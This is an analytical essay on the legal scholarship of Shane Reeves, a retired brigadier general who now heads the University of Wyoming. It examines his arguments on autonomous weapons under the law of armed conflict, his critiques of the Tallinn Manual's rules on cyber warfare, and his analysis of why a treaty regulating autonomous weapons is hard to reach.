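# Shane Reeves on Autonomous Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict

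## Who Shane Reeves is and what the law of armed conflict requires

Shane R. Reeves is an American military lawyer and scholar, a retired Army brigadier general who became president of the University of Wyoming on 1 July 2026. He writes about the law of armed conflict (often called international humanitarian law), the treaties and customary rules on how war may be fought. Nearly always with co-authors, he has applied that law to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. He and his co-authors have argued that a ban on these weapons would be premature, and a 2021 paper discusses the prospects for a treaty. The views in this work are personal and are not US policy.

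Reeves graduated from the US Military Academy at West Point in 1996 and led soldiers in a cavalry regiment as an armor officer. In 2003, after law school, he moved to the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the Army's legal branch. *BG Shane Reeves*, a profile from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, lists his posts as lawyer for an armored brigade at Taji in Iraq, senior prosecutor at Fort Riley in Kansas, and deputy staff judge advocate at Joint Special Operations Command, the headquarters over the military's most secretive units. According to West Point's own *BG Shane Reeves*, he also taught in the academy's law department for ten years, ending as its head, and he founded the Lieber Institute. In April 2021 West Point (2021) announced his appointment as dean, the academy's chief academic officer. Victor (2026) reported in *UW's new president inherits 'momentum' and challenges,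 his predecessor says* that he left the Army in 2026 after a 30-year career and became the University of Wyoming's 29th president.

A lawyer in a combat brigade works alongside the officers who plan operations and tells the commander whether a proposed attack is lawful. The lawyer has to give this advice quickly, with incomplete intelligence, and in terms the commander can act on. Reeves's experience applying the existing rules in this role is relevant to any claim that they are workable. It is less helpful for predicting how targeting software will behave in a place its designers did not foresee, which is a question for engineers and testers.

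His recent comments on AI are almost all about education. In spring 2026, while still dean, he told 7220 Sports, a Wyoming sports site, that AI was changing higher education and the economy and that he wanted graduates to succeed in it. In August he told Klingsporn (2026), in *Despite headwinds, University of Wyoming's new president is bullish on the future*, that universities had worked in basically the same way for a thousand years, but that AI has made information easy to get, so what matters now is how students apply it. In his September address to the university, covered by McFarland (2026) in *University Of Wyoming President*, he said that "knowledge is no longer the advantage; judgment is the advantage." He added that adopting AI was not a choice, and that critical thinking must not atrophy as students learn to use it.

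These remarks come closest to war in the September speech, where he listed AI infrastructure and national security among the things the university's research should serve. He was making a point about Wyoming's economy. His views on weapons are in his legal articles, not his remarks about classrooms, and the articles require considerable knowledge of law.

### Where the rules come from

The law of armed conflict applies equally to both sides of a war, whoever started it. Part of it is treaty law, which binds only the states that join each treaty. The main treaties are the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, and Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains the most detailed rules on attacks. The United States has signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it.

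The other part is custom, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as legally binding. A customary rule binds even states that never joined the treaty where it was later written down. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, gives the example of the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The ban first appeared in the Hague rules, and Article 35 of Additional Protocol I repeats it. Because it is also custom, it binds the United States, which is not a party to the Protocol. The core rules on distinction and proportionality also bind the United States as custom, although it does not accept every detail of the Protocol as customary.

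### The rules on attacks

Military necessity and humanity underlie the rest of the law of armed conflict. Military necessity permits the force needed to defeat the enemy, but only within the law. A commander cannot use it to justify breaking a specific rule, because States already took military needs into account when they negotiated the rules. Humanity forbids suffering and destruction not needed for a legitimate military purpose.

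Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. An ammunition depot next to an apartment block is a military objective because it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, but the apartment block is not. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless, so applying the rule takes more than recognising a uniform or a rifle.

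The rule of proportionality covers the people in the apartments. A lawful attack may kill civilians, but the rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. No treaty contains a formula for weighing the two. Both are forecasts, so the actual outcome doesn't determine whether an attack was lawful. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia based the test on what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the information available.

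The law also requires precautions in attack, which Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, which for the depot might mean a smaller warhead or a strike at an hour when the street is empty. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit. And they must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

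That last duty is difficult to apply to an autonomous weapon. A bus full of refugees may park beside the depot after the operator has activated the weapon and before it strikes. If the operator is watching and can intervene, the case resembles any other attack. If not, the commander has to deal with the danger in advance, for instance by confining the weapon to an area and a period in which such a change is very unlikely, or by relying on the weapon to detect the bus and abort. People bear the duty in every case, but when they can't intervene, they have to fulfill it earlier and with more guesswork.

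### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

All of those rules concern how someone uses a weapon. A separate set concerns the weapon itself, and the legal argument over autonomous weapons depends heavily on this distinction. Schmitt, then chairman of the international law department at the US Naval War College, illustrates it with a rifle and a biological weapon. A rifle remains a lawful weapon even if a soldier unlawfully shoots a civilian with it. A biological weapon is unlawful in itself, so a state may not use one even against enemy troops, whom it could lawfully shoot.

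A weapon can be unlawful in itself on any of three grounds:

- It is of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. This ground protects combatants only, Schmitt notes, since other rules already forbid attacks on civilians.
- It is indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can aim it at a specific military objective or confine its effects to one. A contagious disease fails on this count.
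- A specific rule bans it, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does for germ weapons.

Autonomy by itself does not obviously meet any of the three. An autonomous weapon may fire the same missile as a piloted aircraft, so the wound is no worse, and whether anyone can direct it at a military objective depends on the system and where it is used. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, however, concluded that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to meet legal standards and that governments should ban them. Schmitt wrote his article in reply, arguing that if such weapons could not comply, customary law would already make them unlawful without a new treaty, and that if only some could not, states should judge each system and each use separately.

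The distinction is well established in law, and Schmitt is right that the 2012 report blurred it. But states sometimes ban by treaty a weapon that a careful army could use lawfully, because they have seen what less careful armies do with it. More than 160 states have given up anti-personnel landmines under a 1997 treaty, for example, while states outside the treaty may still use them within the general rules. So a finding that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves counters the claim that they are already illegal, but doesn't settle whether states would be wise to prohibit them.

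States usually assess whether a weapon is unlawful in itself during a weapons review, a legal check of a new weapon before they field it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons under Defense Department policy since 1974.

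Any argument that existing law can cope with new technology depends heavily on these reviews, but they have an evident weakness in that each state reviews its own weapons. No outside body checks the work, and the Protocol does not require a state to publish the result or use a particular method. A reviewer of rifle ammunition can fire it into gelatin and measure the wound. For an autonomous weapon, the reviewer also needs to know how reliably the software tells a tank from a tractor in the terrain and weather where commanders mean to use it, and a software update can make an earlier review out of date. Congress has taken an interest in such reviews. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, summarises a provision on legal reviews in the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

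### The American definition

Countries have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. American lawyers use the definition in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."

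The 2023 version removed the word "human" from the 2012 phrase "a human operator". The deletion, which Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, changes little because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so long as they can select and engage targets without further input. In 2013, Schmitt gave the examples of the Aegis system on American warships and the Patriot on land, which the United States had operated for years against incoming missiles. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" missile that a pilot locks onto a target is semi-autonomous because the pilot has selected the target, even though nobody steers the missile afterwards.

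In practice the boundary is imprecise. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm hunts for them one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group that a person selected or has begun choosing targets itself.

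A weapon's classification can also depend on orders as much as on engineering. The American company Anduril makes the Altius, a drone that can carry out an entire mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether it attacks. Under the analysis in Just Security, the Altius is therefore semi-autonomous as used, though a commander could presumably change that without modifying the drone.

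Whether autonomous weapons exist yet also depends on the definition. Schmitt wrote in 2013 that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage. But Israel's Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars, dates from the early 1990s and arguably fits the Pentagon's definition. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can select and strike targets without an operator. Both drones weaken arguments that rely on autonomous weapons being hypothetical.

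Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no formal definition. US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level varies with the weapon and the setting. Those who authorise or operate such weapons must also do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the 2023 revision kept this requirement. Because the directive is department policy, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress or other states, but the rules on distinction and proportionality would bind American forces even if the directive were withdrawn.

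CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. In July the update was still pending and the 2023 definition remained in force; the deadline was 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate defense bill that would make some of the directive's testing rules law and forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless "appropriate levels of human judgment" are part of the process. The bill also does not define that phrase.

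## Whether existing law is enough for autonomous weapons and cyber operations

In June 2013 Reeves and Jeffrey Thurnher, another serving Army officer, who taught law at the Naval War College, published *Are We Reaching a Tipping Point?*, which opposes a ban on autonomous weapons. The article also discusses whether soldiers must try to capture an enemy before killing him and whether armed forces may attack civilian hackers. In all three disputes, Reeves and Thurnher thought campaigners and scholars were pushing the law of armed conflict too far towards humanity, at the expense of military necessity.

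### The balance and who keeps it

Reeves and Thurnher start from the premise that every rule in the law of armed conflict is already a compromise between military necessity and humanity. Letting necessity dominate leads to atrocities of the kind that tribunals punished after the Second World War, while letting humanity dominate gives armies rules they find unworkable and stop obeying. They conclude that humanity cannot be treated as a separate rule added to the others. They accused the International Committee of the Red Cross of doing this in its 2009 guidance, which implied that soldiers should give an enemy the chance to surrender where there is plainly no need to kill him. In their view, the law obliges soldiers to accept a clear surrender but not to offer the opportunity.

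This argument is persuasive about how to read existing rules, but it is a much weaker objection to a new treaty. States that negotiated a ban would be striking a new balance, as they did when they renounced small explosive projectiles in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, and Reeves and Thurnher insist that states may revise the law.

Their next premise is that states should keep the balance, because states make the law and suffer most when it goes wrong. The second reason is open to dispute, since civilians in a bombarded town may suffer more than their state does. The premise also doesn't fit well with a picture of states on one side and campaigners on the other. In April 2013 a UN special rapporteur had already recommended suspending development of autonomous weapons until states agreed on rules, and at least 26 states later called for a ban, as Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy noted in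 their 2021 paper, *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law*. Reeves and Thurnher addressed their warning especially to states that regularly fight. Those states' participation matters in practice because a treaty binds only the states that join it, but other states have the same authority to propose new law.

Reeves and Thurnher also argued that campaign groups weigh only humanity, citing Human Rights Watch's mission statement, and that such groups lack the military expertise to judge the balance between humanity and military necessity. This may explain a group's conclusions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A critic could as easily point out that Reeves and Thurnher, as Army officers, had professional reasons to value military necessity. They also set aside the moral objections to autonomous weapons as outside their scope. States have acted on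 similar objections before. Simmons (2016) attributes the landmine ban to "deeper humanitarian concerns" that would apply even to a mine able to spare civilians.

### A weapon for an empty desert

Reeves and Thurnher also answered Human Rights Watch's legal argument, made in a 2012 report, that autonomous weapons would generally be unable to tell soldiers from civilians, especially in contemporary combat. They replied that some battlefields have no civilians, so a weapon with virtually no ability to tell them apart might still be lawful underwater, in a desert, in space or even in cyberspace.

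Suppose a drone can recognise a vehicle but can't tell a tank from a school bus. A commander sends it over a stretch of desert that reconnaissance has shown to be empty except for an enemy armoured column, and sets it to shut down after an hour. The commander has made the distinction that the drone can't, by choosing a place and time in which every vehicle is a military objective. Over a city, the same drone would hit buses and ambulances as readily as tanks, so launching it there would be unlawful. Because the desert attack is lawful, the drone is not unlawful in itself.

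The reasoning is sound, but it applies to fewer places than the list suggests. Herders cross deserts and fishing boats cross the sea, so the commander needs good, recent intelligence. If the weapon attacks people, an absence of civilians isn't enough, because the law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or lying wounded. Cyberspace is the weakest example because military and civilian traffic share the same cables, and Reeves later wrote that the two are extremely difficult to separate.

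An American weapons review can turn the desert example into a formal limit. McKee and Colclough (2025), in *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, explain that if the three tests do not show a weapon to be unlawful in itself, the reviewing attorney also assesses restrictions on its use and the plan for employing it. The attorney may also recommend training or rules of engagement. The drone, for example, could be approved for open desert only. That limit would depend on commanders respecting it when the fighting moved into a town.

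### Why a ban would be premature

The last premise is that a ban would come too early. Autonomous weapons might protect civilians better than current weapons do, and a ban would then deny commanders that protection for civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had made a similar argument in a 2009 book. As Schieman recounts, Arkin reasoned that because soldiers frequently break the law, robots need only behave better than soldiers, not perfectly. The United States told other governments in 2017 that autonomy could make targeting more precise and so prevent accidental civilian deaths.

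Reeves and Thurnher conceded that nobody could predict how likely this was. But it is just as uncertain whether the weapons will prove worse, and if they do, delaying a ban will harm civilians. They asked that states have time for a comprehensive review but did not say what finding or date would make a ban timely.

Ten years later Reeves gave a different reason. Hosting the West Point podcast episode *Artificial Intelligence on the Modern Battlefield* (2023), he recalled failed attempts to keep aircraft out of war and called a pre-emptive ban "a losing effort". He argued that new technology always ends up being used in battle. This argument is about whether a ban can work, so it would apply equally to a weapon that plainly endangered civilians. However, when his guests described programming legal limits into weapons, he said he found this difficult for distinction, which international law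 makes an obligation of states.

According to Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, campaigners first sought a total ban on autonomous weapons, then a ban on offensive ones only, and then meaningful human control. In May 2021 the Red Cross called for new binding rules. These would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the targets, duration and area of use, and require human supervision.

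The desert example is a poor answer to the Red Cross. The drone was lawful because its area and duration were limited, and the Red Cross would require such limits by rule instead of leaving them to each commander. Reeves's arguments are stronger against the proposed prohibition on targeting people with autonomous weapons. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, so states would give up attacks that the law now permits. They could reasonably ask first for evidence that these weapons make more mistakes than soldiers do.

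### What has aged since 2013

Reeves and Thurnher wrote that nobody had built or even designed a fully autonomous weapon. This was doubtful at the time, because the Aegis and Patriot defences already fitted the Pentagon definition they quoted. In a separate article, Thurnher had discussed the growing autonomy of American systems and mentioned the Navy's Phalanx, a gun that defends ships. Reeves and Thurnher's statement makes sense only if "fully autonomous" means something narrower than the Pentagon definition, such as operating without human supervision.

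The 2021 paper has the same difficulty. Reeves and colleagues wrote that states had not yet fielded fully automated lethal weapons, but also that several states had weapons that use AI to select targets, most of them defensive and under human supervision. They gave Israel's Harpy as an example. They also described ATLAS, an American programme meant to let combat vehicles find, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than crews could by hand.

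By 2025 even the narrower claim was hard to maintain, because Russia had used the V2U attack drone in combat. The evidence that the V2U can work without an operator comes from Ukraine, a party to the war, and even if it can, that does not prove it selected any particular target without one.

The V2U weakens the case for waiting, because governments and investigators can now examine wreckage, software and the results of strikes, which is the sort of evidence a comprehensive review would need. It does not affect the desert example, which did not depend on which weapons existed in 2013.

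The 2013 article's reassurance about American policy has also become less convincing. Reeves and Thurnher reported that the United States had no plans to develop fully autonomous weapons, and that its 2012 directive required appropriate human judgment over "every decision to use lethal force". But the directive, which they quoted in a footnote, refers only to human judgment over "the use of force". A commander who launches a weapon that picks its own targets can meet the directive's standard, but it is hard to see how he could exercise judgment over every decision to use lethal force.

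### "Strong arguments" and a condition

Reeves and colleagues were more guarded about the law in their 2021 paper. After reporting the American and British view that existing law is sufficient, they wrote that there are "strong arguments" for its adequacy, "assuming states properly interpret and apply this legal framework". Their sources included Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, who concluded in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) that states could apply the traditional principles to autonomous weapons despite the challenges.

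Strong arguments can still be outweighed, so this falls well short of saying that existing law is certainly enough. The condition also matters a great deal. The law of armed conflict covers every attack by an autonomous weapon, and in that sense there is no gap. But two governments could read the rules in good faith and disagree about how reliably a weapon must recognise its targets, or whether an operator must be able to call it back. Reeves and colleagues suggested that an international agreement might settle what a commander must know before using such a weapon, whether it needs a human override, and what its sensors must be able to detect.

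They then listed several objections without trying to rebut them. One is that a machine can't judge proportionality, which requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Defenders of existing law can reply that the duty falls on people, and that a commander can make the judgment before launch. This reply works for a short mission against a known target, but less well for a weapon that circles for hours and chooses among targets whose value and surroundings the commander has never seen. Engineers also can't easily test a machine's own judgment, because lawyers have no formula for the right answers. Marco Sassòli, an international lawyer whom the paper cites, thought that machines might eventually be able to assess whether an attack is lawful, but that it may be wise to restrict their use in some settings for now.

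Another objection, which Human Rights Watch made in 2015, is that autonomous weapons would leave nobody accountable for unlawful killings. That is too broad, because a commander who deliberately sends one against civilians commits a war crime, as he would with a rifle. Blame is harder to assign when a commander is reckless. For example, he might know that his drones sometimes mistake buses for troop carriers, launch them anyway and kill the passengers of a bus. He would not have intended their deaths, and the programmer may have finished work years earlier. Jens Ohlin, another scholar cited in the paper, thought that international law could deal with intentional crimes involving these weapons but might be poorly equipped for reckless ones. States could close this gap by making such recklessness a crime, without banning the weapons.

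### Cyber operations

Reeves's work on cyber war is a useful check on his position because it examines particular rules in detail. In the 2013 article, he and Thurnher defended the *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding guide to how existing law applies to cyber warfare. Independent experts led by Schmitt wrote the manual for a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia. Under its Rule 29, civilians are not prohibited from taking a direct part in cyber operations amounting to hostilities, but they lose their protection from attack while they do so. Some press reports treated this as a new licence to kill hackers. Reeves and Thurnher answered that it was the old rule on direct participation, which applies to cyber operations as well as conventional fighting.

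Reeves and Thurnher were right about the rule but harsh on its critics, whom they accused of using a "manipulative tactic" to stop lawful attacks on hackers. A rifleman's part in a battle has a visible beginning and end, but a hacker can plant malicious code in a minute and go home while it does damage for weeks, and it is unclear when he regains his protection. Reeves and Thurnher acknowledged that direct participation is difficult to define but treated this as separate from the outcry over Rule 29, even though a commander can't apply the rule without a definition.

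That same year, Reeves was much more critical of another part of the manual in *The Law of Armed Conflict's "Wicked" Problem* (Wallace and Reeves, 2013), written with David Wallace, then deputy head of West Point's law department. The article examines the *levée en masse*, a mass uprising in which the inhabitants of unoccupied territory take up arms against an approaching invader without having had time to organise. The Third Geneva Convention gives participants combatant status, so the enemy may attack them but must treat them as prisoners of war on capture. They need no uniform or commander, but they must carry their arms openly and obey the laws of war. One of the article's examples is Wake Island in December 1941, where more than sixty American civilians joined the ground fighting against a Japanese invasion.

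Rule 27 of the *Tallinn Manual* extends this status to people who resist an invasion by cyber means. Wallace and Reeves called the idea unworkable. Nobody carries a computer openly as a weapon, and owning one doesn't show that a person is taking part, so an attacker can't tell participants from their neighbours. Keeping the category would therefore lead armies to mistake civilians for combatants. Hackers can also strike far beyond the invaded territory, and too few people have the skills for a mass uprising. Wallace and Reeves proposed abolishing the category in cyber war and requiring hacker groups to meet most of the conditions for militias: a responsible commander, a distinctive sign and respect for the laws of war. Other hackers would remain civilians, but would risk attack and prosecution if they took a direct part in the fighting.

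Their criticism is stronger than their remedy, since an enemy at the other end of a network can't see a badge on a hacker's jacket. The problem persisted in the war in Ukraine, when hackers defaced the website of the broadcaster Russia Today with the word "Nazi". JURIST's *Cyber Warfare and Levées en Masse in International Humanitarian Law* (2022) describes the rules on mass uprisings as stretched to their limits by such attacks. Wallace and Reeves had concluded in 2013 that the world could not keep relying on "a static version of the existing law".

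Wallace and Reeves (2020), in *Protecting Critical Infrastructure in Cyber Warfare*, went further and called for a treaty. Their concern was the systems that a society cannot do without, such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals. In December 2015, during the armed conflict in Ukraine, a cyber attack cut off electricity to 225,000 customers, and the Ukrainian government blamed Russian security services. Wallace and Reeves took the existing rules in turn:

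- Distinction protects infrastructure that serves only civilians. Most of it also serves the armed forces, which makes it a military objective.
- Proportionality permits even extensive civilian harm if the military advantage is large enough, and disabling an enemy's infrastructure can bring a very large advantage.
- Precautions need only be feasible. They may change how an attacker proceeds, but will rarely stop the attack.

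An operation that destroys only data may fall entirely outside these rules, because most of the Tallinn experts did not regard data as an "object" of attack. Wallace and Reeves judged the existing protections "inadequate".

Wallace and Reeves took Article 56 of Additional Protocol I as their model. It forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when these are military objectives, if an attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A site can lose this protection if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Wallace and Reeves wanted a similar rule against cyber attacks that would cover more kinds of infrastructure. They acknowledged that the United States had rejected Article 56, which makes it an awkward model for a treaty that would need American support.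 They hoped states would join out of self-interest, since advanced countries depend most on this infrastructure and a state that broke the treaty would risk losing its protection.

Reeves does not believe that existing law is enough for every new technology. He wanted a treaty on cyber attacks against infrastructure before the worst had happened, but he and Thurnher thought a ban on autonomous weapons premature. One legal reason for treating them differently is that existing rules allow many of the cyber attacks on a power grid that Wallace and Reeves wanted to prevent, but already forbid the indiscriminate attacks that critics of autonomous weapons fear most. Another possible reason is that hackers had already shut down part of a grid, while autonomous weapons still seemed hypothetical. The V2U has considerably weakened this second reason. Reeves and Wallace went through the rules one by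 one for the power grid, but Reeves and his co-authors did not do this for a specific autonomous weapon in either 2013 or 2021.

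## Why a treaty on autonomous weapons is hard to reach

Reeves's 2021 paper with Ronald Alcala and Amy McCarthy, two colleagues in West Point's law department, is mostly about diplomacy. Since 2017, states had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it restricts. The states could not agree even on whether new law was needed. Reeves and his colleagues tried to explain why, and thought a binding treaty unlikely.

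### A narrow window

The paper's first point is that states have the most influence over a technology while it is scarce and expensive, and lose much of that influence once it is cheap and widespread. Its example of acting early is the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before any state had fielded one, though the United States and others were apparently developing them. Its example of a technology that had already spread is the commercial drone, which the Islamic State bought and adapted to drop explosives. In 2017 the group carried out from 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria.

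Wallace and Reeves (2013), in *Non-State Armed Groups and Technology*, had already warned that armed groups could use new tools, including cyber operations, to offset the advantages of states. They warned that civilians would suffer, either in a single devastating attack or because the principle of distinction would gradually break down.

Reeves and colleagues thought states still had time to write rules for AI because research required very large data centres, which only governments and big companies could afford. Their own example weakens this point, since the Islamic State bought its drones rather than developing them. Training software to recognise targets can be expensive, but copying the finished software costs almost nothing, and a small drone can carry the chip that runs it.

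The urgency is also in tension with Reeves and Thurnher's 2013 request that states have time for a comprehensive review before any ban. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, had described the underlying dilemma in 1980: early on, nobody knows what harm a technology will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to control. Reeves stressed the lack of knowledge in 2013 and the loss of control in 2021. The two positions are compatible if states use the review period to draft limits short of a ban. But without a deadline, a government that opposes any treaty can always ask for more study.

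### Defining the weapon

Reeves and colleagues argue that states cannot meaningfully regulate autonomous weapons until they share an understanding of what they are regulating. They sorted existing definitions by whether they focus on the role of the human operator, the capability of the machine, or the task it performs. Israel's Harpy drone is a useful test of these definitions. *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) describes how the Harpy searches an area for enemy radars, identifies one by its signal and dives into it. Its operators don't need to know the radar's position before launch.

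The American definition depends on the operator's role, and the Harpy meets it because nobody has to intervene after launch. Human Rights Watch also classifies weapons by the operator's role, distinguishing those that fire only on a human command, those that a person supervises and can override, and those that act with no human input. It counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to matter. The Harpy is autonomous under this test too.

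Britain's 2018 definition instead depended on the machine's abilities, requiring a system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A Harpy can recognise a radar signal but cannot understand why the commander wants the radar destroyed, so it is not autonomous under this definition. Few if any existing weapons would be. A government using this definition could therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up any weapons it already had.

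The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon by its tasks, as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, because the law of armed conflict mostly regulates those functions. The Harpy does both, so it fits this definition. Switzerland's definition is broader and includes weapons that only partially replace a human in tasks the law governs, so it could arguably cover a system that finds targets but leaves the firing to a person.

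So only the British definition classifies the Harpy differently. The families also overlap. In a 2024 reply to the UN Secretary-General's request for states' views on autonomous weapons, the United States said its definition was based on the function a machine performs, not on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is, because technical criteria go out of date.

States have since found common wording for lethal autonomous weapons, which the expert group adopted as a working characterisation on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained in a session transcribed by the United Nations that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. A weapon falls inside it if the people planning an attack name only a class of targets and the weapon decides which members to attack, as when a Harpy is sent to destroy whatever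 radars it finds. A weapon can fall outside it if they choose a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation.

Consensus on the text was easier to reach than Reeves and colleagues had supposed, perhaps because little depended on it. Turkey joined on the understanding that the text was descriptive and created no new obligations. It still opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument.

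### What a treaty might contain

Reeves and colleagues did not expect a ban. They thought the likeliest result was a framework that applied existing law to autonomous weapons in more detail, because this would attract the most states. Besides the rules on commanders' knowledge, human override and sensors, they suggested that a treaty might:

- affirm that the law of armed conflict governs these weapons
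- require a weapons review before deployment
- require meaningful human control, a proposed standard with no agreed definition
- clarify who is accountable, including states, when a weapon uses force unlawfully.

This list is still relevant. In den Bosch presented the expert group's agreed elements a few days after their adoption, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements affirm that existing law applies, require control and human judgment, and cover accountability and risk reduction at each stage of a weapon's life.

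It was harder to get states to accept such terms as law. When Reeves and colleagues wrote, the United States, Britain, Israel, Russia and Turkey opposed a ban, and the United States, Britain and Russia did not support negotiating any treaty. China favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development, which would have left it free to keep pace with its rivals. France and Germany proposed a political declaration instead of a treaty.

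Reeves and his co-authors focus on the United States, which has not ratified Additional Protocol I or the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. They expected it to reject limits that would reduce its fighting power, especially if it thought its adversaries would cheat. Cheating would be hard to detect. An inspector can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for an operator's approval may depend on a software setting that someone can change in minutes.

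### Six factors from the history of weapons

Reeves and colleagues then drew on a 2015 study by legal scholar Sean Watts of why states accepted limits on some weapons and refused them on others. Watts found that three old principles best predicted whether states would accept limits: unnecessary suffering, discrimination (whether an attacker can direct the weapon at lawful targets) and honour. He added six traits of the weapons themselves, which Reeves and colleagues applied to autonomous weapons.

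| Factor | Historical pattern | Finding of Reeves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States rarely give up weapons that work well | Counts against regulation |
| Novelty | Weapons with familiar ancestors meet less resistance | Unclear |
| Deployment | States accept limits more easily on weapons they have not yet fielded | Hard to assess; depends on the definition and on timing |
| Medical compatibility | States more often regulate weapons whose wounds medics cannot readily treat | Does not favour regulation |
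| Disruptiveness | Strong powers accept limits on weapons that threaten their position | May favour limits on sale and transfer |
| Notoriety | Public hostility encourages regulation | May favour regulation, but opinion depends on context |

The strongest evidence for their pessimism about a treaty is how effective autonomous weapons could be. The weapons could react faster than people, stay in action for longer, and keep soldiers out of danger. They could also keep fighting where jamming cuts the link to an operator, which is a large advantage against an enemy skilled at jamming. Medical compatibility, meaning whether doctors can treat a weapon's wounds, also makes a ban less likely, because a missile makes the same wound whether a person or a machine selects the target. By contrast, states did ban weapons that injure with plastic fragments, which surgeons cannot find by X-ray.

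A weapon's novelty has not reliably predicted whether states would regulate it. Armies accepted missiles as a development of the catapult, while states broadly regulated poison gas and germ weapons, which had no such precursor. But submarines and nuclear weapons were also new, and both proved hard to regulate. An autonomous weapon could be seen as familiar or new, either as a better guided missile or as the first weapon to select whom it kills.

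The deployment of autonomous weapons was hard to assess in 2021 because it depended on which weapons counted as autonomous. At least 30 countries already had defensive systems that used AI to select targets under human supervision. Since then, deployment has become a greater obstacle to a treaty. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for new rules, names Ukraine as a place where autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield.

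Reeves and colleagues reasoned that autonomous weapons would not much disrupt the ranking of the major powers if they all had them. Smaller states and armed groups could gain more. The major powers might therefore agree to control exports while keeping the weapons for themselves, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb. Poorer states would have reason to object to this.

As evidence of the weapons' notoriety, the paper cites an Ipsos poll from late 2018, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Across 26 countries, 61% of respondents opposed using autonomous weapons, 22% were in favor and 17% were unsure. In the United States, 52% were opposed. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz had found that Americans became more supportive when they understood that the weapons would protect US troops. A government that wants to keep autonomous weapons will describe them that way,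 so the 61% figure probably overstates the public pressure it would face.

Reeves and colleagues concluded that attempts to regulate autonomous weapons "may ultimately prove unsuccessful". Their six findings do not establish this, since two count against regulation, two are unclear, and two give it some support. A forecast would require knowing how much each factor matters, and they assign no weights, though they describe notoriety, which favours regulation, as one of the strongest historical indicators. They also never work through the three principles that Watts ranked above all six traits. Critics of autonomous weapons have their best arguments on discrimination and honour, so this omission probably makes a treaty look less likely.

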